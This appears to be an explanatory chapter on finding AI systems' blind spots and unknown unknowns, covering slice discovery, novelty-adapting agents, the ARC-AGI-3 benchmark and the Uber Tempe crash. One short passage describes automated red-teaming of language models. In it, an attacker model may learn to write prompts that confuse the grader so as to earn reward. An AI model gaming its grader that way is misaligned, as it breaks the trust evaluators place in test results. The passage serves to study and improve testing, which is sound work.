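Developers often have a test set with correct labels, so they know which answers are wrong. It is harder to find what the errors have in common. A slice is a group of items that share a characteristic, and slice discovery is the search for slices on which a model does badly.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from medicine. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. Models trained to detect collapsed lungs have learned to look for the drain, so they often miss patients who do not have one. These patients may need a diagnosis most urgently. If the records do not say who has a drain, nobody can directly calculate the error rate for patients without one.

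Spotlight, a method from d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, searches the features in the last layer of a neural network before its output. Similar inputs tend to have similar features there, so the method looks for a region with many errors. It gives item i, with features xᵢ, the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

where μ is the centre of the region and τ determines its size. With τ = 0.25, an item at the centre has a weight of 1, an item at distance 1 has a weight of 0.75, and anything at distance 2 or more has no weight. The method adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. Loss is a measure of error, usually −ln p for a classifier, where p is the probability that it gave to the correct answer. If p is 0.4 the loss is 0.9, and if p is 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes count for more.

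Spotlight requires the weights to add up to a minimum, because otherwise the region would shrink to the single worst item. The minimum was 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. To find another region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the items it has already highlighted and searches again.

For a model that guessed the gender of faces, the first five regions the method found contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The method had no labels for any of these groups. For a model that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the method found reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative. Listing the reviews with the highest loss would not have revealed this, because almost all of them were mislabeled, such as an angry complaint with a high star rating. Results for chest X-rays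 and a question-answering task were less clear.

A model can do badly where it has little confidence, so a region with high loss is not always a blind spot. In a set of film ratings, for instance, one high-loss region consisted mostly of action and adventure films about which the model was very uncertain.

Domino also describes the groups it finds in words. It places images and text in a shared space of features, where a photograph of a dog in snow lies near the phrase "a dog in snow". It then groups items by their features, their correct labels and the model's answers, and describes each group using phrases that lie close to it.

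Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, in 1,235 settings that each had at least one known weak slice. Some slices were rare in the training data. Others had many wrong labels, or lacked a feature that usually accompanied the correct answer, as with the chest drains. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35% of settings.

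### Can people use the groups?

A group of images has little practical use until someone works out what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could do this correctly. The study focused on a model's failures to detect airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli in everyday photographs.

Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 images. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's errors. For each group, the students described a kind of image, such as broccoli on pizza, on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers then found other images that fitted the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below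 the model's overall accuracy for that object.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Students found the Domino and PlaneSpot groups easier to describe, but this did not mean their descriptions were right. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of those groups.

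Johnson and colleagues suggest that slice discovery methods mislead people because they select errors. Suppose that a model misses the broccoli in 15 photographs of pizza and finds it in 300 others. A slice discovery method may gather the 15 failures into one group, or slice. Anyone who sees only that slice will conclude that the model fails to find broccoli on pizza, although it succeeds in more than 95% of the 315 photographs. Earlier studies had often judged slices by whether people could describe them, so they may have overestimated how useful the methods were.

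The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions.

The study was small, and its participants knew about machine learning but were not specialists in a subject such as medicine. The researchers also had to leave out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they could not find at least 15 images matching each one. The results therefore provide the least evidence about rare kinds of image, which developers often overlook. It is still sound advice for developers to test their explanation on new examples, and deliberately look for examples that contradict it, before collecting new data or delaying a product.

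### Searching for language models' failures

A program can write new test items for a language model, so testers don't need a fixed pool, and developers can automate most of Beat the Machine. One model writes prompts that might produce a false or unwanted reply, the model under test answers, and another model grades the answers. The first model then writes variations on the prompts that produced false or unwanted replies.

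The grader replaces the trusted judges, and its mistakes can distort the results. When bad replies are rare, most of its alarms may be false, as with rare novel-class items. If 1% of replies are bad, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, only about 15% of the replies it flags will be bad. People need to check a sample of the flagged replies to estimate how many alarms are false, and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many failures the grader missed. If the grader and the model under test have learned the same falsehood, the grader will approve it every time.

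An automated search can also exploit its reward, much as some Mechanical Turk workers did. If the program earns a point whenever the grader flags an answer, it may learn to write prompts that confuse the grader. Bansal and Weld's objection also applies, since 500 successful prompts may be variations on a single trick.

The hit rate, or the share of prompts that produce a bad reply, depends on the skill of the program that wrote the prompts as well as the weakness of the model. Even if every hit is real, a 30% hit rate is not an estimate of how often ordinary users will get a bad reply, because they do not choose their questions to cause one.

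### What it means to find nothing

Checking a random sample of a model's confident answers can put an upper limit on its error rate. If people check 300 such answers and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the model is wrong in less than 1% of such cases, because with a 1% error rate the chance of finding no mistakes would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But a sample of that size would miss a blind spot that affects 1 answer in 10,000 about 97% of the time. The limit also applies only to the kind of data the sample came from.

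A guided search is more likely than random sampling to find a blind spot. But if it finds none, that does not limit how common the mistakes could be, as a random sample would, because the algorithm did not choose its queries at random. It may have grouped the items by the wrong features. If the pool contains no white dogs, no search of it will reveal that the model calls them cats. People can look for examples outside the pool, but only ones they think of.

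How much an unsuccessful search should reassure a developer depends on how often the method finds blind spots that exist. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious blind spot, and uses a method that finds 36% of such blind spots and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to 39% (0.32 ÷ 0.82). The 36% is Domino's success rate on slices that its developers already knew about, and the rate for blind spots that nobody has thought of could be quite different. D'Eon and colleagues acknowledge that Spotlight can show that a systematic error exists but cannot prove that there are none.

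## What must an agent do after it meets something new?

The insect classifier can set a strange photograph aside until a biologist looks at it. An agent, a program that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal, often has to keep acting. Suppose an agent is playing Science Birds, a research version of the video game Angry Birds. It launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs sheltering inside block structures. Between two levels, gravity weakens. The birds, pigs and blocks look the same, so a detector that examines images has nothing to flag, but every shot now flies too far.

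To hit a pig after the game changes, the agent must do more than detect the change. In *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) divide the agent's job into detection (recognising that the environment has changed), characterization (working out what is different) and accommodation (changing the agent's own model to match). The agent should do this without relearning the game, because most of what it knew about birds and blocks is still true.

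They also distinguish novelty from ordinary uncertainty. A novelty is an unexpected change that lasts, whereas the agent's model should already allow for slight variation in a bird's flight from shot to shot. One odd shot is weak evidence of novelty. An agent loses points while it waits for more shots, but if it reacts too soon, it may change a model that was correct.

### DARPA's programme

In February 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme to work on this problem. DARPA (2019) noted that AI systems had mastered chess and Go but coped badly with the changing conditions troops face, such as shifting weather and unfamiliar terrain. According to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), work began in November 2019 and was due to continue until 2023.

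DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novelty as situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". It treated open-set recognition as too narrow, because methods that spot a new letter or animal species do not address changes in the environment, task or goals while a system is running.

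DARPA also complained that researchers usually invented the novelties on which they tested their own solutions. SAIL-ON therefore divided the work among three groups:

- Novelty designers each chose a domain, such as a board game, and wrote software to generate novel situations in it.
- Agent builders developed systems to identify, characterize and respond to those situations.
- A government team checked the agents independently and was to try the technology on a military application.

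The plan had three phases, of 18, 12 and 12 months. DARPA required each agent to be tested in several domains, which made it harder for builders to tailor an agent to one game.

Science Birds was one of these domains. In another, CartPole++, an agent pushes a cart in any of four directions to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. In PogoStick, set in the Minecraft-based world Polycraft, the agent gathers materials and trades with other characters to make a pogo stick. A team from the University of Southern California and Purdue University used Monopoly.

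DARPA wanted separate measures of whether an agent correctly identified a change and how well it then acted. Both would depend on how many examples of the new situation the agent had seen, such as how many poker hands it had played since sevens became wild. In Science Birds, an evaluator could record how many shots an agent needed to notice weaker gravity and how many more it needed to recover its old score. An agent that noticed at once but never adjusted its aim would do well only on the first measure.

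### Kinds of change

DARPA's solicitation included a draft hierarchy of novelty but warned that its levels might be incomplete or in the wrong order. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, lists its nine varieties: object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. Mohan and colleagues use a similar list of eight, six of which have examples in Science Birds:

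| Type of novelty | What changes | Example in Science Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | A property of a known object | Birds leave the slingshot faster |
| Class | A new type of object | An orange bird appears |
| Interaction | How objects affect one another | Red birds pass through platforms |
| Activity | How objects behave | Platforms move up and down |
| Constraint | A rule that affects everything | Gravity changes |
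| Process | Something that happens without any agent or object causing it | A storm alters birds' flight |

The other two types are new actions and new goals. None of their three domains had an example of either.

Langley wanted a theory that would predict which changes are hardest to handle. He describes an environment by its setting in space and time, the structures in it, the processes that change those structures, and the constraints on what can happen. A novelty changes one or more of these. He suggests, for example, that agents will recover more easily from changes to objects and their attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities.

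Langley also expects a global change to do more damage than a local one, but he expects agents to recover from it faster. Weaker gravity, for example, would spoil every shot, but the agent could learn about the change from each one. If a single platform began to move, the agent might play many levels before it hit that platform and learned anything. He proposed these ideas as hypotheses for experiments to test.

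Researchers in different areas also used the word "novelty" to mean different things. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) proposes a formal definition meant to work for symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and image recognition. It distinguishes three problems: tolerating novel disturbances to normal input, detecting novel items, and adapting to them. In the game Science Birds, an agent should tolerate a repainted sky, detect an orange bird, and adapt to weaker gravity.

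Mohan and colleagues give a definition for agents that plan. They describe an environment as

E = (S, A, H, F, G, O)

where S is the set of possible states, A the agent's actions, and H the things that happen outside the agent's control. F determines which state follows each action or happening, G is the set of goal states, and O determines what the agent can observe. A novelty is a function ν that changes at least one of these and produces a new environment, E′ = ν(E). The agent's own model, D, was a good approximation of E but is a poor one of E′. Weaker gravity changes F, since the same launch now leads to a different landing place. It leaves O alone, which is why the screen looks normal.

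### How HYDRA repairs its model

Mohan and colleagues built HYDRA, a general design for such agents, and used it for Science Birds, CartPole++ and PogoStick. HYDRA represents each game in a planning language called PDDL+, which separates the agent's actions from events and processes outside its control. In Science Birds, launching a bird is an action, its flight is a process, and its collision with a block is an event. Gravity is part of the description of flight, so the agent can revise how it models gravity without changing the rest of the model.

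*Heuristic Search For Physics-Based Problems* (2023) describes how HYDRA plays. The agent receives a list of the objects in a level and their positions, adds background knowledge such as the birds' masses, and turns this information into a planning problem. It then searches for a plan, launches a bird, observes the result and plans again from there.

Planning again is enough if a block has merely fallen in an unexpected place, but it does not correct the model. If the program still has the old value for gravity, its next shot will miss for the same reason as the last one.

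HYDRA therefore also monitors its own behaviour. It checks its observations for unexpected content, compares the changes in the game with those its model predicted, and tracks how well it is performing. An orange bird could trigger the first check. Weaker gravity should trigger the second, and perhaps the third as the misses add up. When the monitors find a large enough departure from expectations, HYDRA searches for changes to its model that would explain it.

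A simplified example shows how such a search can work. Suppose the agent launches a bird over flat ground at 45 degrees and 20 metres per second. With gravity at 10 m/s² and no air resistance, its model predicts that the bird will land 40 metres away after 2.8 seconds. It actually lands at 50 metres after 3.5 seconds. The agent tries small changes to its model, simulates the same shot with each one, and continues with those that bring the prediction closer to what happened:

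| Change to the model | Predicted distance | Predicted flight time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 2.8 s |
| Launch speed 21 m/s | 44 m | 3.0 s |
| Launch speed 22.4 m/s | 50 m | 3.2 s |
| Gravity 9 m/s² | 44 m | 3.1 s |
| Gravity 8 m/s² | 50 m | 3.5 s |

Either a faster launch or weaker gravity could explain the distance. The bird follows the same path in both cases, so an agent can tell them apart only by timing the flight. An agent that ignored the timing might attribute the change to a faster launch. It would aim well again, but it would overestimate the energy of every impact by a quarter and mispredict how quickly blocks fall. A repair can therefore restore performance on one part of a task while leaving the model wrong about another.

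Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA adapted to certain types of novelty after few interactions. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, usually needs a great deal of new experience to adapt. An engineer can also see what HYDRA changed, such as its value for gravity from 10 to 8, and check whether the change makes sense. This is rarely possible with a retrained neural network.

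### What repair cannot reach

In the example, the search succeeds because the model already contains gravity. If the model left out wind, the agent would have no number to adjust when a storm began and would need to add a new process. Mohan and colleagues recommend that designers include as many relevant aspects of the environment as they can, but every addition slows planning. They also acknowledge that the number of possible changes is infinite.

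In the crafting tasks of *RAPid-Learn* (2022), an agent can lack a concept it needs. Ordinary trees stop yielding rubber, and a new kind of rubber tree appears. In the easier version, the agent must select a tool called a tree tap, stand in front of a rubber tree and extract the rubber. Its symbolic knowledge has no relation for being "in front of" something, so it cannot describe what it must do by rearranging the facts it has. *RAPid-Learn* lets the agent learn a way to carry out the failed step, using more detailed information than its symbolic planner has.

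HYDRA's tests also simplified diagnosis. Each trial had at most one novelty, which always appeared between episodes of play and then stayed. The researchers defend the limit of one by analogy with machines, where two faults at once are much rarer than one if components fail independently.

Environmental changes are often not independent. Langley imagines an underwater vehicle approaching a volcanic vent, where it meets strong upward currents and chemicals that degrade its batteries. One change of location has caused both problems. If the vehicle slows down, it has to work out how much each problem contributes.

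A trial with one novelty also cannot show whether an agent gets better at handling novelty in general. Langley proposes plotting performance over a long run with several changes. This "novelty response curve" should fall after each change and rise as the agent recovers. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile, like the immune system, which survives an infection and then deals better with later ones. On Langley's curve, an antifragile agent's performance should fall less with later changes or recover faster.

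### Is a designed novelty an unknown unknown?

One objection to SAIL-ON is that somebody had to think of and program every novelty, such as a change in gravity. An agent's success may therefore show only that its builders guessed which novelties the designers would choose.

In its solicitation, DARPA preferred generators that produce novelties unpredictably to those that choose from a large set of prepared situations. It also required designers to ensure that neither the agents nor their builders could easily predict the results. Mohan and colleagues add that novelty depends on the agent's perspective. A change is new to an agent if neither its model nor its training included it, even if the designers knew about it, as with the twig and the insect classifier.

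This reply answers the charge that researchers were writing their own tests, but not the whole objection. The agent builders knew that changes were coming and helped the designers revise the hierarchy of possible kinds of change. A builder who knows that "a rule that affects everything" may change has good reason to make gravity adjustable, which makes gravity closer to a known unknown, at least for the part of the agent that repairs the model.

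The tests are still useful evidence about how agents handle changes when the builders expected the kind of change but not its details. Many real changes are like this, such as worn brakes on a lorry or a river running faster than usual. The tests provide less evidence about changes that nobody on either side imagined, and a game can only contain what its software allows.

### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how agents cope when the whole environment is unfamiliar. It presents a set of small games that it describes as a test of "unknown unknowns". Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting.

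The designers kept words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go", out of the games. They relied only on basic ideas that people share, including objects, simple geometry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals. To check that two games were different enough, they looked for a single program that solved both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

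Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them solved completely. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all.

The score rewards players for learning quickly. For each level it is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above human efficiency. The human figure comes from a typical person among those who completed the level. If that person needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more because they combine ideas from earlier ones. In a game with five levels, an AI that completes only the first three can score at most 40%.

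At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

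| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Provider Adapter | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that retaining Sol's reasoning and compressing its history made a large difference to its score.

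Memory seems to have mattered more than extra reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, far above its best result on the Standard harness. An agent that works out a rule on one move and forgets it before the next uses more actions because it has to rediscover the rule.

Some of Astra's behaviour resembled HYDRA's. On the Standard harness, it wrote compact notes about objects, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run its own programs. In a maze game, Astra first wrote a program for navigation, then added others for combat and for guards on patrol. It also wrote one to compare its predictions with what happened. HYDRA's designers built this cycle of prediction, comparison and repair into their system, while Astra wrote its own version for the game.

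With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that a general-purpose model can efficiently learn the rules of small, unfamiliar worlds, but weaker evidence about open worlds because, as ARC Prize notes, the games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals.

It is also hard to be sure how unfamiliar the games were. The foundation kept its test games private and made them unlike the public examples because it believes models had learned from material related to its earlier benchmarks. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours for a puzzle's number codes, although the prompt had not supplied the colours.

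ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out the detection problem in the Science Birds example. Its players start a strange game with no instructions, so they have good reason to explore. An agent that has hit pigs successfully for a hundred levels gets no warning when gravity changes, and must first discover that its old strategy has stopped working.

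## What happens when driverless cars meet situations nobody planned for?

A driverless car has to notice an unexpected situation and respond to it within seconds, while still moving. Its developers can't list every situation in advance, so they also rely on backups such as emergency braking and human supervisors. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, when the software and all the backups failed.

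### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system approached at about 45 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the software did at each moment.

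The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software could still predict their path from their speed if it kept labeling them as pedestrians.

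Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new. This is how it classified Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
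| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car's software tracked the woman for more than five seconds but never labeled her a pedestrian. Her successive positions showed that she was walking towards the car's lane, but the software discarded them each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for a prediction, the software assumed that she was travelling along the road like other traffic. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could.

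The software then had to handle an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator got no alert when this second began. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact.

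The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Even if the car had started braking without the delay, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Its braking could build at no more than 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Uber later raised the 5 m/s³ limit to 20 m/s³, for which the same calculation gives an impact speed just under 25 mph. The greater failure came in the preceding four seconds, when the software did not predict her path.

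### The backups

Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

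That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and didn't look up until about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond in time to prevent the crash.

People are poor at supervising a machine that seldom fails, and they tend to get worse as it becomes more reliable. Uber nevertheless cut the crew of each car from two people to one about five months before the crash. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager. The state added little protection.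 IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* reports that Arizona's authorities told investigators they had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

### How much of this was unknown?

Only one of these failures clearly involves an unknown unknown. The software's set of possible pedestrian goals did not include crossing a road away from a crosswalk, so it left out part of how pedestrians behave. Uber's staff knew about this behaviour, just as Dietterich's group knew about twigs. The company trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators said they encountered jaywalkers routinely. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash.

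Herzberg belonged to a familiar class, pedestrians, but the software failed to recognise her, perhaps because the bicycle changed her outline. The software could label objects "other", which is a crude form of open-category detection. But when it gave her that label, it assumed she would stay still, which is dangerous to assume about anything unidentified near a traffic lane.

The remaining failures were ordinary faults of design and management. The software discarded an object's past positions when its label changed, a mistake an engineer could have found by testing it with an object that was hard to classify. Uber's managers chose to delay braking, disable Volvo's system and remove the second operator.

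The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs. A critique on the website Visual Expert objects that the list omits the driving system itself. The formal statement of cause does omit it, but in its separate findings the NTSB criticised Uber for failing to manage the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path.

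Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to account for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This shows that Uber had fixed the known problem, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle a different situation.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

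Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Engineers had traditionally focused on malfunctions, which ISO 26262 covers. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed. These hazards come from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits on performance. A triggering condition, such as an unusual road sign, turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

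The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car handles a listed scenario safely | Area 2: developers know that the car may behave dangerously |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: the car would cope with a scenario that nobody has listed | Area 3: the car would behave dangerously, and nobody knows |

Engineers first identify hazards and look for the system shortcomings and conditions that could cause them. They can then improve the design, restrict where the car drives, or have it hand control to a person. They test the known scenarios directly and search for unknown ones through long road trials and simulation. Finding a hazardous scenario moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and making the car handle it safely moves it to Area 1. The 2022 edition also added guidance on monitoring cars after their release, because engineers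 keep looking for unknown scenarios once customers are using them.

"Known" in this scheme means known to the developers, even if the system's own model leaves it out. A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk was an unknown unknown for Uber's software, but for Uber it belonged in Area 2. Since the company already knew of the hazard, it needed to fix the software or make sure that its backups worked.

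### What could show that the unknown region has shrunk?

*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards organisation ASAM, describes the goal as evidence that a car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. The second part is harder to establish. Nobody can count the unknown, unsafe scenarios (Area 3), and any count would depend on how finely they were divided. The risk depends on how often cars will meet such scenarios and how much harm will follow.

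One approach is to set a target from accident statistics and drive far enough to test it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, gives the example of one accident per X km. But deaths are so rare that testing a target for them takes far more driving. Uber's route was 11.2 miles long, so 50,000 trips would cover about 560,000 miles. If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can be 95% confident only that its death rate is below about one per 187,000 miles. In the United States, the rate for all traffic is a little over one per 100 million miles. To show with the same confidence that a car does no worse than one per 100 million, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a death. A major software change could make the earlier miles less relevant.

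Developers can learn faster from events short of a crash, such as hard braking or an operator taking over. They could group these events by type and use the Good–Turing estimator to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new type. If a fleet records 2,000 hazardous events and 40 types appear only once, that chance is about 2%. A falling figure would suggest that the developers have seen most of what the cars encounter.

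However, this works only if the cars keep driving in similar conditions and someone recognises the events as hazardous. It also counts a scraped bumper and a death equally. In simulation, a falling rate of discovery may just mean that the search has become repetitive, as Bansal and Weld found in searches for classifiers' blind spots. Developers could check for this by having a separate team write scenarios and keep them secret until the test, much as DARPA did in SAIL-ON.

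### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars already treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before proceeding, and the power cut caused so many requests at once that some cars had to wait for an answer. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, and would improve its emergency plans.

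Asking a person for help is a form of abstention, and it works only while someone is free to answer. Horvitz's automated receptionist took into account how busy the staff were, but the stranded cars apparently depended on a quick reply. Stopping is also much safer when one car does it than when many do, because together they can block buses and fire engines. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have exposed the problem. ISO 21448 covers remote assistance where it can affect safety, so developers have a reason to test that assistance under heavy load.

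Another of Waymo's recent problems was more like the Tempe crash, in that the software handled a known hazard badly. In October 2025, US regulators opened an investigation into whether Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, a rule every human driver is supposed to know. The company issued a software recall in December.

These incidents occurred in a fleet with a good overall record. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas and reported that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury. This is the company's own study, and an average over ordinary days is weak evidence about an event that affects the whole fleet at once.

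### Reliable organisations

Several of the failures in Tempe were the company's rather than the software's. Eight months after the crash, Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that people and AI must together form a "high-reliability organisation" wherever errors could be catastrophic. Researchers coined this term for organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, after studying aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and the electricity grid. They identified five features, and Uber's record on them was mostly poor:

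- **Preoccupation with failure.** Members assume that there are failures they have not yet seen. They study near misses and take a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. In less than a year, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, but continued to check recordings only occasionally.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** People with different expertise look for several explanations of the same event. Uber's software acted on one label at a time, and the company had switched off Volvo's independent system.
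- **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always keeps close track of what the system is doing. Uber left this to one person in each car, with nobody checking on her.
- **Commitment to resilience.** Teams practise improvising in response to surprises. Uber's operators did rehearse emergencies during training, but this was no help when the operator was not watching the road.
- **Flexible structure.** Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and reports spread widely so that they reach someone with the right expertise. Uber gave all employees a way to request a halt to testing only after the crash.

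Dietterich wanted engineers to build these features into AI systems too. A system could combine several different models, monitor its own behaviour for anomalies, and send each problem to the operator with the right expertise.

Dietterich also concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. His example was the South Wales police's face recognition system, which found 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms over 15 deployments, so about 91% of its alarms were false. Officers at a public event can check each match carefully, but an officer facing a possibly armed suspect cannot, so he thought the technology should not be used in body cameras.

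His last proposal was that AI should monitor the people for signs such as complacency and overconfidence, and have the power to halt operations. Uber adopted a modest version of this after the crash, using a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. Overconfidence in a management team is much harder to detect, and a system that could halt operations would have its own blind spots.

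### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents*, published in 1984 after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresees, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds more ways for parts to interact.

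Perrow also saw a dilemma for organisations whose systems are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires central control, so that everyone responds quickly and in the same way, but complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes how high-reliability organisations try to do both by centralising goals and safety culture while leaving decisions to the people closest to the problem.

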